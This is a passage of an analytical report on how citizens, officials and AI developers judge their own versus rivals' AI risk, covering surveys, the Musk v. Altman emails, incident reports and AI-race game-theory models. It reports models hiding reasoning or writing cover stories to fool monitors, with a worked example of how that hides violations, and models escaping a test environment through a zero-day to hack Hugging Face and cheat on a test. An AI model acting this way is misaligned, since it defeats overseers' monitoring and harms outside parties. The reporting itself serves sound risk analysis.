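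Everyone in the final sample of 403 knew which country the chatbot supposedly came from, because Liu and colleagues excluded 40 people who couldn't recall its name or country. The researchers also expected people with an inflated sense of their nation's importance to be especially hard on the Chinese chatbot. Those people were harder to persuade, but equally so whichever country the chatbot was said to come from.

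The experiment could rule out only effects on persuasion larger than about 0.28 standard deviations, so a smaller effect may exist, even one as large as the label's effect on trust (0.26). No group skipped the conversation, so part of the rise from 25 to 36 might have happened without it, because people who start far from the middle of a scale often move toward it when they answer again. That wouldn't affect the comparison between labels.

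People who say they distrust a rival's AI may therefore be influenced by it almost as much as by their own country's. That makes stated trust a poor guide to behavior, at least in a short conversation about a topic unrelated to the chatbot's safety. People might react differently if the Chinese system ran the local power grid.

*One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, a seminar paper on public feeling about foreign and domestic AI, describes an experiment in which participants judged the same model, presented as coming from their own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. The paper concludes that people judge AI partly by the geopolitical identity it represents. With only the two national labels, the experiment couldn't show whether people favor their own country's AI or penalize the rival's. Comparing the domestic model with the open-source one would measure favoritism, and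 comparing the rival's model with the open-source one would measure hostility, provided that people have no strong feelings about open-source software.

### Why trust doesn't measure accident danger

The share of people who say in a poll that they trust a country can be a poor measure of how much risk they see there. Suppose everyone says they trust a country if they put the yearly chance of a serious AI accident there below 5%. If they all put it at 4.9% for their own country and 5.1% for the rival, 100% will trust their own country and nobody will trust the rival, although the two estimates differ by only 0.2 percentage points. If they put it at 1% and 4%, everyone will trust both countries, and the poll won't show the 3-point difference.

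Trust in a regulator also leaves out what the regulator has to deal with. Imagine an American who thinks that, without regulation, American AI systems would have a 10% yearly chance of causing a serious accident, because American companies are in a great hurry. She thinks the chance for Chinese systems would be 4%. She expects American regulators to prevent half of the accidents and Chinese regulators to prevent a fifth:

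- American systems: 10% × 0.5 = 5%
- Chinese systems: 4% × 0.8 = 3.2%

She would tell a pollster that she trusts the United States more than China to regulate AI, yet she thinks American AI is more likely than Chinese AI to cause an accident. Her own-rival gap is −1.8 points.

The word "regulate" is also broad and could make people think of privacy, jobs, censorship or fake videos. Someone who distrusts China because of its censorship may have no opinion about whether Chinese engineers can keep an AI system under control. People who do think about control might even see strict censorship as a sign that the Chinese government would rein in a dangerous company.

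Thinking a country is ahead in AI is different from trusting it. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 American adults, in which 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, and a third weren't sure. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a London consultancy. In 11 of the countries, a clear majority thought China was ahead, though it was not the most trusted country.

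People who think China is ahead in AI may worry less about a Chinese accident, because they credit its engineers with the skill to avoid one, or they may worry more, because a more powerful system would do more damage if it escaped. They have a clearer reason to worry more about hostile use, because a more capable rival can do more harm on purpose.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports that in a survey of nine countries, people who saw AI as riskier were more likely to support military uses of it. The researchers had predicted the opposite. They suggest that some people may see AI as both very promising and very dangerous. Respondents still cared about human oversight, since weapons that kill without it were the least popular use in every country. So people who support their country's military AI don't necessarily consider it safe.

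### Accidents by country, and the views of officials

Researchers have often asked people whether AI is dangerous. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, lists loss of control among people's main concerns, along with job losses and privacy. But studies that ask people how likely an accident is with their own country's AI compared with a rival's are hard to find, if any exist. How differently citizens judge the two risks is therefore unknown, and figures on trust don't measure that difference.

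It's also hard to find a study of how officials judge their own country's AI and a rival's. Among surveys of policymakers, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) comes closest. It reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 that asked local policymakers in the United States what they expected AI to do to their community and their country between 2025 and 2050. Most expected serious risks to society, and 48% expected fewer local jobs. They were judging AI in general, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would worry more about a Chinese system than an American one. Local officials also have little to do with controlling advanced AI.

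Military officers are more likely than the general public to deal with a rival's systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the United States Military Academy with the public. The researchers measured trust in AI partly by asking whether people agreed that "artificial intelligence is dangerous". The statement doesn't specify whose AI, so people who agreed could have feared an accident or an enemy.

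*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that machine-learning researchers who were undergraduates in the United States trusted the Chinese government, military and technology companies less than those who were undergraduates in China. Expertise evidently doesn't remove national differences in trust, though neither group was asked whose systems were more likely to fail.

Friedman's surveys of national security officials would be easy to adapt. Half of a group could estimate the chance that an American company will have a serious AI accident before a Chinese company does, and the other half the chance that a Chinese company will have one first. Both wordings are needed because his officials tended to believe whichever claim they saw. Researchers would also need to ask separately about deliberate attacks. They would have to put the same questions to Chinese officials,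 which may be the hardest part to arrange.

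## AI developers judging their own and their competitors' systems

Some AI executives have said under oath what they think of their rivals. In spring 2026 a California court heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The evidence included years of private emails. Together with other statements by the founders, these emails show why three groups each decided that the world needed another AI laboratory. Nobody in the emails estimates the chance of an escape the way the imaginary managers of laboratories A and B did.

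### Three laboratories and the rivals they distrusted

In a May 2015 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Altman and Musk launched OpenAI that December. Two months later Musk complained that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

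Musk testified that OpenAI exists because of his quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk thought Page wasn't taking the risks of AI seriously, and that Page called him a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital life. Musk's complaint about Page is partly about accidents, but the concern in the emails is mostly who would hold power over a system that worked.

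In 2017 OpenAI was planning a for-profit company, and Musk wanted a majority stake and initial control. Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to him that they shared his fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create a dictatorship using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks. For the same reason, they didn't want a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. He had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they thought he might change his mind. They also admitted that the prospect of money had kept them from raising the problem earlier, and Musk replied that he had had enough.

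Dario Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former employees. He wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). By 2026 he was giving a more personal reason. In a Bloomberg interview transcribed by Cockatoo, he said that disagreements about safety were not enough reason to leave, but that it is hard to keep working with people whose honesty and values you don't trust. He wrote in his private notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation.

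By April 2023, Musk also distrusted OpenAI. That month he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he had created it as a counterweight to Google, but that it had become a closed, for-profit company close to Microsoft. TheWrap reports that he then offered to create a third option. According to Inquirer's *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI*, he said that an AI built to seek the truth "might be the best path to safety" because it would find humans too interesting to annihilate. He founded xAI that year.

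Each founder attributed the danger at the rival to its leaders' character or motives, which new safeguards wouldn't change. In court, Musk argued that OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought a profit. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him whether he knew about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for its published account of a model's limits and safety tests. Musk asked why it would be a card. Savitt also suggested that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge, which is roughly what McKenna found with drivers and passengers.

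Savitt then asked Musk whether his argument applied to his own company, a kind of question people rarely ask themselves. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk said running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk" and agreed that xAI has this risk too.

The emails and testimony are imperfect evidence, because the parties had reasons to release messages that helped them and to describe old quarrels in their own favor. The verdict doesn't show whose distrust was justified either, because the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours without ruling on their merits, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

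### "Better that we get there first"

All three groups feared AI and built it anyway. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI whatever we do.
2. It matters a great deal who builds it first.
3. Our system would be safer than the one that would otherwise come first.
4. Our joining in wouldn't create more danger than it removes.

If all four claims are true, someone terrified of AI should start an AI laboratory. The online commenter kouteiheika quotes a passage, attributed to Anthropic, that describes the company's position as "a calculated bet" based on similar reasoning, that if powerful AI is coming anyway, laboratories that care about safety should be among the leaders.

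Altman's email of May 2015 assumes the first premise. But Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired as an adviser at OpenAI in 2017, proposed an alternative, according to a New Yorker account cited by the blog Astral Codex Ten. He suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body to deploy the technology safely. He recalled that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. We don't know whether other laboratories would have joined the coalition, and people can't find out if they have given up on cooperation.

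The second premise depends on how large a lead the winner gets. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified for Musk, said that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). If he is wrong and several laboratories develop AGI at about the same time, a new laboratory adds a source of accidents instead of replacing one. Suppose the rival's system has a 20% chance of escaping and ours has a 10% chance. If only the rival builds, the chance of an escape is 20%. If both build and the escapes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%, so building our system increases the danger even though it is safer than the rival's.

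The third premise is that the developer really is safer than its rivals. In a February 2015 blog post, Altman wrote that good regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". A founder who says this needs evidence that he is one of the good guys. The usual evidence is his own sincerity, but most founders are sincere. Matuschak notes in *Anthropic* that the company's early statement of its views on safety doesn't discuss the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who will all face pressure to go faster. Anthropic could be more careful than OpenAI at its founding and less careful after ten years of competing with it.

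The fourth premise is easiest to test with numbers. Suppose that only the first system matters, that the danger is 20% if the rival wins and 10% if we do, and that entering gives us an even chance of winning. Suppose also that the extra competition adds 3 points to the danger whoever wins. The founders calculate

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% + 3% = 18%

which is lower than 20%, so they enter. If their own danger is really 18%, though, the result is

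0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 20% + 3% = 22%

and they have made matters worse. They were right that their system was safer than the rival's, but they were wrong about how much safer. A modest amount of optimism about oneself can therefore reverse the conclusion.

Founders also have to consider who will imitate them. In 2015, OpenAI's founders were thinking about whether they or Google would come first, but their decision also helped to produce Anthropic and xAI. People who had helped to build OpenAI left and started both companies within eight years of its launch, using much the same argument.

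### Do developers feel more in control than they are?

Nobody seems to have tested AI developers for an illusion of control. We can compare their work with the situations that produce the illusion in experiments, but any conclusion would be an inference, and each comparison has a weak point.

| Cue | Equivalent in a developer's work | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Developers pick their own training methods and safeguards | Klusowski and colleagues found that choosing adds little confidence by itself |
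| Familiarity | They use their own model every day | They also know more of its faults |
| Involvement | They work on one model for months | The evidence comes from small, old experiments |
| Power | Executives can delay a release or order a shutdown | These powers may really reduce the danger |

OpenAI's founders expected to have power. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious, and he suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two others. The proposal assumed that the technology would obey its owner. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they hadn't thought seriously about what success would mean, because doing so had seemed hubristic.

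Working with a model every day could strengthen a developer's feeling of control. Developers often ask a model to write out its reasoning so that they or a monitoring program can catch it planning to break a rule. A developer who reads many pages of sensible reasoning sees a close connection between what she intended and what the model does. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the monitors.

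Hidden reasoning can make a model look safer when it isn't. Suppose that a model breaks rules in 50 of every 1,000 tasks, and that monitors catch 90% of the violations when it reasons openly and 30% when it hides its reasoning. The developers see 45 violations in the first case and 15 in the second. Developers who don't know that the model is hiding its reasoning will think that their training has removed two thirds of the violations.

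But the employees who spoke to Mills evidently did notice, and it frightened them, so working closely with a model doesn't always create an illusion of control.

### What the 2026 incident reports blame

Developers had to explain several accidents in 2026, and their explanations give some idea of whether they excuse themselves. The best-known accident is the attack on Hugging Face in July. According to Freedom Bunker, a website sceptical of the industry's warnings, OpenAI admitted that several of its models, including an unreleased one, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test of hacking skill. They escaped through a zero-day flaw, a weakness that the software's makers don't yet know about. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and investigated the attack, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to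 steal the answers.

OpenAI's account therefore describes both a software flaw and the models' readiness to attack another company for a better score. An engineer can fix the flaw in a day, but the models' behavior is likely to last longer. According to Mills, researchers trace it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests. More capable models are better at reward hacking.

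Anthropic, Meta and Google also had breaches during tests in 2026. Anthropic's disclosure described misconfigured evaluations, and Meta blamed a partner's misconfiguration. Meta's explanation may be true, but it is the more convenient of the two because the cause is temporary and someone else's. A misconfiguration can explain how a model reached systems it shouldn't have, but not why it attacked them. Developers could find out how much the misconfiguration mattered by running older, weaker models in a sealed copy of the same faulty environment. If those models did nothing wrong, the misconfiguration alone can't explain the breach, and correcting it would leave much of the danger in place.

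In other statements, the companies accept more responsibility. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI's spokesperson said that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. These admissions are general, so a company can make them and still excuse particular accidents without contradicting itself.

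In an August 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei denied that warnings from him or any other AI leader were the main reason the public dislikes AI. He blamed a distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry that goes back decades. This is not a textbook case of self-serving bias, because he defended his competitors along with himself, and he may well be right about the distrust.

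We can't conclude from these cases that AI companies explain accidents in a self-serving way, because the companies have mostly explained their own accidents. To show a self-serving bias, we would need to compare a company's explanation of its own accident with its explanation of a rival's, ideally for two accidents of the same kind.

### The most optimistic groups build

Developers could underestimate the danger of their systems even if nobody in the industry is biased. Suppose ten groups could each build the same powerful AI system, which has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Their estimates of that chance are 4%, 8%, 12%, 16%, 18%, 22%, 24%, 28%, 32% and 36%, which average exactly 20%. Each group will build the system only if its estimate is below 10%. The first two groups therefore build it, and their average estimate is 6%, less than a third of the true risk.

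The economist Eric Van den Steen argued in 2004 that when people disagree and each picks the option that looks best to them, they tend to pick options they overrate. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several well-meaning groups can act alone, the decision falls to the most optimistic one. More groups make the problem worse. If each group builds when it estimates the danger below 10%, and each independently has a 20% chance of making such an estimate, the chance that at least one builds is 67% with five groups, 89% with ten and 99% with twenty.

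So far the example explains why builders underrate the danger, but not why they would trust their own system more than a rival's. Now suppose that each group has its own design, that every design carries a 20% danger, and that a group's errors about one design are unrelated to its errors about the others. Each group builds only if it estimates the danger of its own design at below 10%. The builders' estimates for their own designs will again average 6%. Their estimates for other groups' designs will average 20%, because their decision to build did not depend on those estimates. The builders will therefore rate their own designs 14 points safer than their rivals', although no group favors itself when it estimates.

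The two builders could correct their mistake by asking why the other eight declined. If all ten groups pooled their estimates, they would get 20% and none would build. But a group that suspects the others of timidity or bad judgment won't learn much from their refusal.

In February 2015 Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat" the year before, so these founders didn't think AI was harmless. If the argument for building it first persuaded them, its force depended on how much safer they expected their own system to be than Google's. We should then expect founders to be people who see an unusually large difference in safety between their own system and a rival's, whatever they think of AI in general. People who feared AI just as much but didn't expect to handle it better than Google had no such reason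 to start a company.

Resignations can have a similar effect inside a laboratory. If the ten estimates came from ten employees of one company, and the three most worried quit, the average among those who stayed would fall from 20% to about 15% without anybody changing their mind. Astral Codex Ten lists several researchers who left. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was "gambling with our lives".

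### Developers who fear their own systems

There seems to be no published survey in which AI company staff rate their own laboratory against others, which would be the most direct measure of whether they trust their own more than its rivals. The closest is a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, but the question was about AI in general.

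More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believe the companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain. Some of her sources think researchers can solve the problem, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Since the sources are anonymous and chose to talk to a journalist, we can't tell how many of their colleagues agree.

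Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. This resembles the disagreement between engineers and managers over the Space Shuttle, except that some AI executives are also warning about the risks. In September 2026 Amodei called for slowing the improvement of AI models. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), agreed that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits that companies could exceed only once they understood how their models behave.

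VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the leaders of both companies went further on 30 November. Amodei suggested that Congress should require independent audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. They warned that we might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond our understanding.

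A simple illusion of control doesn't easily explain these warnings, because the people with the most control over the systems are saying that they may lose it. But the warnings don't show that developers have stopped judging their own systems safer than their rivals'. An executive who put the danger at 15% for his own company and 30% for a competitor would fear both, and would have good reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. Amodei wrote that only a law could ensure that every company complied. Someone might want such a law because they expect to act responsibly and doubt that others will, or because they expect nobody to, themselves included.

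We can learn somewhat more from what developers do. A company that thought its own system was the most dangerous in the industry would have a strong reason to stop working on it, even if nobody else stopped. Anthropic has pushed back some releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, so it took the danger seriously enough to lose time. But it kept competing with its rivals, as we would expect of people who still accept the third premise.

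### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest AI companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, unlike the many businesses that adapt small models. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Anthropic's competitor Meta, made a similar charge when Anthropic announced it had stopped a large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Fortune reports that he called the warning a way to manipulate legislators into restricting open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Freedom Bunker notes that the November warnings came days after Anthropic sold shares to the public for a record $94 billion.

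Astral Codex Ten replies that the leaders were saying the same things before they had AI companies to promote. Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Altman published his warning ten months before OpenAI's launch. The blog adds that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. One is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger.

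The early dates are good evidence that the fears are sincere, and the private emails are further evidence. In the first message proposing a laboratory, Altman told Musk that they would aggressively support all regulation, though he was writing to a possible donor who was known to worry about AI. A month later he mentioned a letter he had drafted on regulation. He thought it best to release it after the laboratory was under way, with a message saying that the project had made him think about what constraints the world needs. Altman seems to have believed in regulation and to have planned how his support for it would look.

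Sacks's argument about costs could be right even if the people who proposed the rules are honestly afraid, because the rules could still favor large companies. According to VandeHei and Allen, safety advocates reply that small models anyone can download and customize may have few safeguards left, so exempting them would leave out part of the danger.

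## Whether these biases make rivals race

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a system for suspending work on the most advanced AI everywhere at once, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, reported that few people expected anyone to meet that condition soon. Anthropic and OpenAI were then each releasing a new model every four to six weeks. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could harm everybody, so it is puzzling that this danger doesn't bring rivals together. One explanation relies on biased judgment and has five steps:

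1. Each side underestimates the accident danger of its own AI.
2. Each side overestimates the accident danger of its rival's AI.
3. Biases such as the illusion of control and self-serving attribution cause both errors.
4. The errors change what the two sides do.
5. The danger of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, therefore fails to unite them.

The first two steps are plausible but unmeasured. NASA's managers greatly underestimated the danger of their own Shuttle, yet some AI executives and employees warn loudly about their own systems. Surveys of citizens mostly measure trust, which is a poor indicator of the accidents people expect.

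Bias is not the only possible explanation for the third step. The groups that decide to build may simply be the ones whose risk estimates came out lowest, and each side knows more about its own safeguards than about its rival's. The explanation hardly matters for predicting a race, because managers who believe their own system is safer will act on that belief whatever its source. It matters more for preventing a race, because managers who lack information about a rival can learn from an inspection, while managers who excuse their own failures may not.

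### What the errors do to a decision

Suppose that laboratories A and B are racing to build the first very powerful system, and that only the first one matters. Each laboratory's system has a true accident danger of 20%. Each laboratory's managers believe the danger is 5% for their own system and 30% for the rival's. If A's managers think they have an even chance of winning, the race looks to them like a danger of

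0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%

Now suppose the two sides could agree to pause. Both put the danger of a pause at 12%, since somebody might cheat or a third laboratory might carry on. A's managers should prefer the pause, which is the safer choice, even though they are badly wrong about both systems.

They choose differently if they expect to win 80% of the time. The race then looks like a danger of

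0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

and the pause loses. Each extra 10 points of winning chance replaces some of the rival's 30% with their own 5%, which removes 2.5 points of danger. The race and the pause look equally dangerous at a winning chance of 72%. Managers with correct beliefs would see a danger of 20% however likely they were to win, so confidence about winning would give them no reason to feel safer.

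The two errors have different effects, as the table shows when we separate them.

| A's beliefs about its own and B's danger | Racing at even odds | Racing with an 80% chance of winning | Standing aside while B builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% (correct) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5% and 20% | 12.5% | 8% | 20% |
| 20% and 30% | 25% | 22% | 30% |
| 5% and 30% | 17.5% | 10% | 30% |

Underestimating the danger of their own technology is enough to make confident managers reject the pause. Overestimating the danger of the rival's technology makes them more willing to accept the pause, because a race they might lose looks worse. But if nobody is offering a pause, they must choose between racing and standing aside, and overestimating the danger of the rival's technology then pushes them to race.

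The figures also depend on another error. A and B can't both have an 80% chance of winning, so if each believes it does, at least one is overconfident. This mistake is easy to make with AI because, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two countries may disagree about which is stronger. They worry that both could enter a war expecting to win.

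Recent history gives little support to anyone claiming an 80% chance of winning. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. A small gap doesn't prove that the odds are even, since one country might have more computing power for the final stage, but it should make either side hesitate to claim such high odds.

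### Races without any bias

A race can be dangerous even if everyone judges the danger correctly. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed this with a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety level builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

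Teams value their own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. They value a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is their enmity. If e is 0, they don't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in that case the cut only adds danger. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss balance:

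s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With e = 0.5, there is no danger. The teams know exactly what they are risking in both cases, which differ only in the teams' enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues didn't include bias, but we can add it by changing one assumption, so that each team underestimates its own accident risk by a fifth and judges its rival's correctly.

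| Enmity | Chance of disaster, correct beliefs | Chance of disaster, each team underestimates its own danger by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |

The same modest bias has a large effect between hostile rivals but no effect between mild ones. This supports the fourth step of the argument, since bias can change conduct. It also weakens the fifth, because hostile rivals face a 50% chance of disaster even without bias.

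*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why a shared danger may fail to restrain even careful rivals. Economists usually expect competitors to wait when an investment is irreversible and may go badly wrong. But a disaster caused by either company's AI would ruin both. Each company would suffer the same ruin whether it or its rival went first, so only the prize for going first distinguishes the two outcomes.

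The risk of a shared disaster affects whether A wants to go first unless the two systems seem equally dangerous. Suppose each side would lose 100 in a disaster. If both systems have a 20% chance of causing one, A expects to lose 20 whichever side goes first. If A's managers instead put the chance at 5% for their own system and 30% for B's, they expect to lose 5 by going first and 30 by letting B go first. The shared danger then gives them a reason to hurry, and the worse they think a disaster would be, the stronger that reason is.

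Market structure can also produce a race, even if no firm thinks itself safer than the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed and the danger rises. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching their goal would, on average, leave them worse off.

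### Whether rivals would rather stop

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*. Advocates of a race assume that the first state to build artificial superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumption makes the race disastrous. A rival that expects to lose everything may attack the leader's data centers first. A system able to defeat armies would be catastrophic if it escaped human control. If its owners did control it, they would have enough power to end democracy at home.

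If so, states face what game theorists call a trust dilemma. Each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by racing even if the other holds back.

In a trust dilemma, restraint can be the better choice even for a side that thinks its rival will probably race. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. A side that races alone gets 2, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, restraint is worth 10q to A, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Restraint is better whenever q is above 1/9 (about 11%). Katzke and Futerman argue for this reason that a treaty could work even if the two sides' ways of checking on each other were far from perfect.

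Biased beliefs could spoil this. A's managers might trust their own safeguards so much that they value racing alone at 9 instead of 2. To hold back, they would then need to be at least 50% sure that B was holding back too. If they valued racing alone at 11, they would see the trust dilemma as a prisoner's dilemma and race whatever B did, even with perfect inspections.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a state that races without underestimating anything. In their example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. It therefore builds, because 10% is less than 20%. This decision depends on the 20% figure, which is a guess about what China intends. Rendall and colleagues think that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing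 to superintelligence. If they are right and the true figure is below 10%, the United States would be safer not building, regardless of its opinion of Chinese engineering.

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked when a state would gain by pausing. They assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both sides and measured the harm from a catastrophe as a multiple of the prize for winning safely. When the harm is small, both sides race. When it is large enough, both pause out of self-interest. In between, there can be either a trust dilemma or a situation in which the leader pauses and the side that is behind races to overtake it.

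Roussel and colleagues note that states act on the harm they perceive. They also act on the probability they perceive. Suppose a state is certain to win and compares racing with having no superintelligence. If the risk of catastrophe is 15%, racing is worthwhile as long as the harm from a catastrophe is less than 5.7 times the benefit of winning (0.85 / 0.15). If the state believes the risk is 5%, racing seems worthwhile until the harm reaches 19 times the benefit (0.95 / 0.05). Overconfidence about safety could therefore cancel out a large rise in how much people fear a catastrophe.

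Roussel and colleagues also found that states are more willing to pause when neither is sure it could win, which fits the earlier calculation about A's winning chance. They present evidence that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing. In one poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable, though the people polled don't decide whether their country races.

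How much a country would gain by winning is also uncertain. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning would let one country dominate the others completely. If they are right, a country that overestimates the gain may race even if it judges both sides' safeguards correctly.

### A race in the laboratory

People may behave differently from the rational or slightly biased players in models. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival technology companies. Many ran out of time, failed a comprehension test or dropped out, and the main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

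In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. Unsafe development also paid more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

A winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose all the points from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

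| Maximum chance of a setback | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their willingness to take risks, measured by a separate gambling task, would affect how often they played unsafe. Neither prediction held. The difference between the 10% group and the others was only just significant, and it may have little to do with risk, because the researchers added that group later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

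The rival's previous move predicted people's choices better. In one analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The association was weaker, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, possibly because some pairs consisted of two reckless people.

The effect of falling behind, which the study's title refers to, is less certain. When both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by between a quarter and a third. The increase was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and the researchers hadn't planned either test in advance.

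The experiment nevertheless favors incentives over misjudged risk as an explanation of what these people did. Their own chance of a setback was on the screen in every round, so they had little opportunity to underestimate it. And the rules made some unsafe choices profitable for someone who understood them perfectly. Take a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules, with a maximum risk of 90%:

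- If both players always play safe, each ends with 59 points.
- If one player makes a single unsafe choice, she wins outright with 110.4 points and has a 10% chance of losing them, so she can expect about 99.
- Her rival, who played safe throughout, ends with 8.6 points.

Nobody needs an illusion of control to make that one unsafe choice, or to answer it with another.

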